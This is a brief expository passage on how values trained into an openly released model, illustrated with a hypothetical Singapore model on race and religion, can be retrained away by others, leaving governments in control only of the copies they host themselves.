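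Values that an adopter adds to a model are as easy to remove as the ones they replaced. If Singapore publishes a model trained to discuss race and religion in the way its government prefers, a company abroad or a political group in Singapore can retrain it with a few thousand examples. The government can keep its preferred version in schools and public offices by running the service itself, but it has no such control over the copies other people download.
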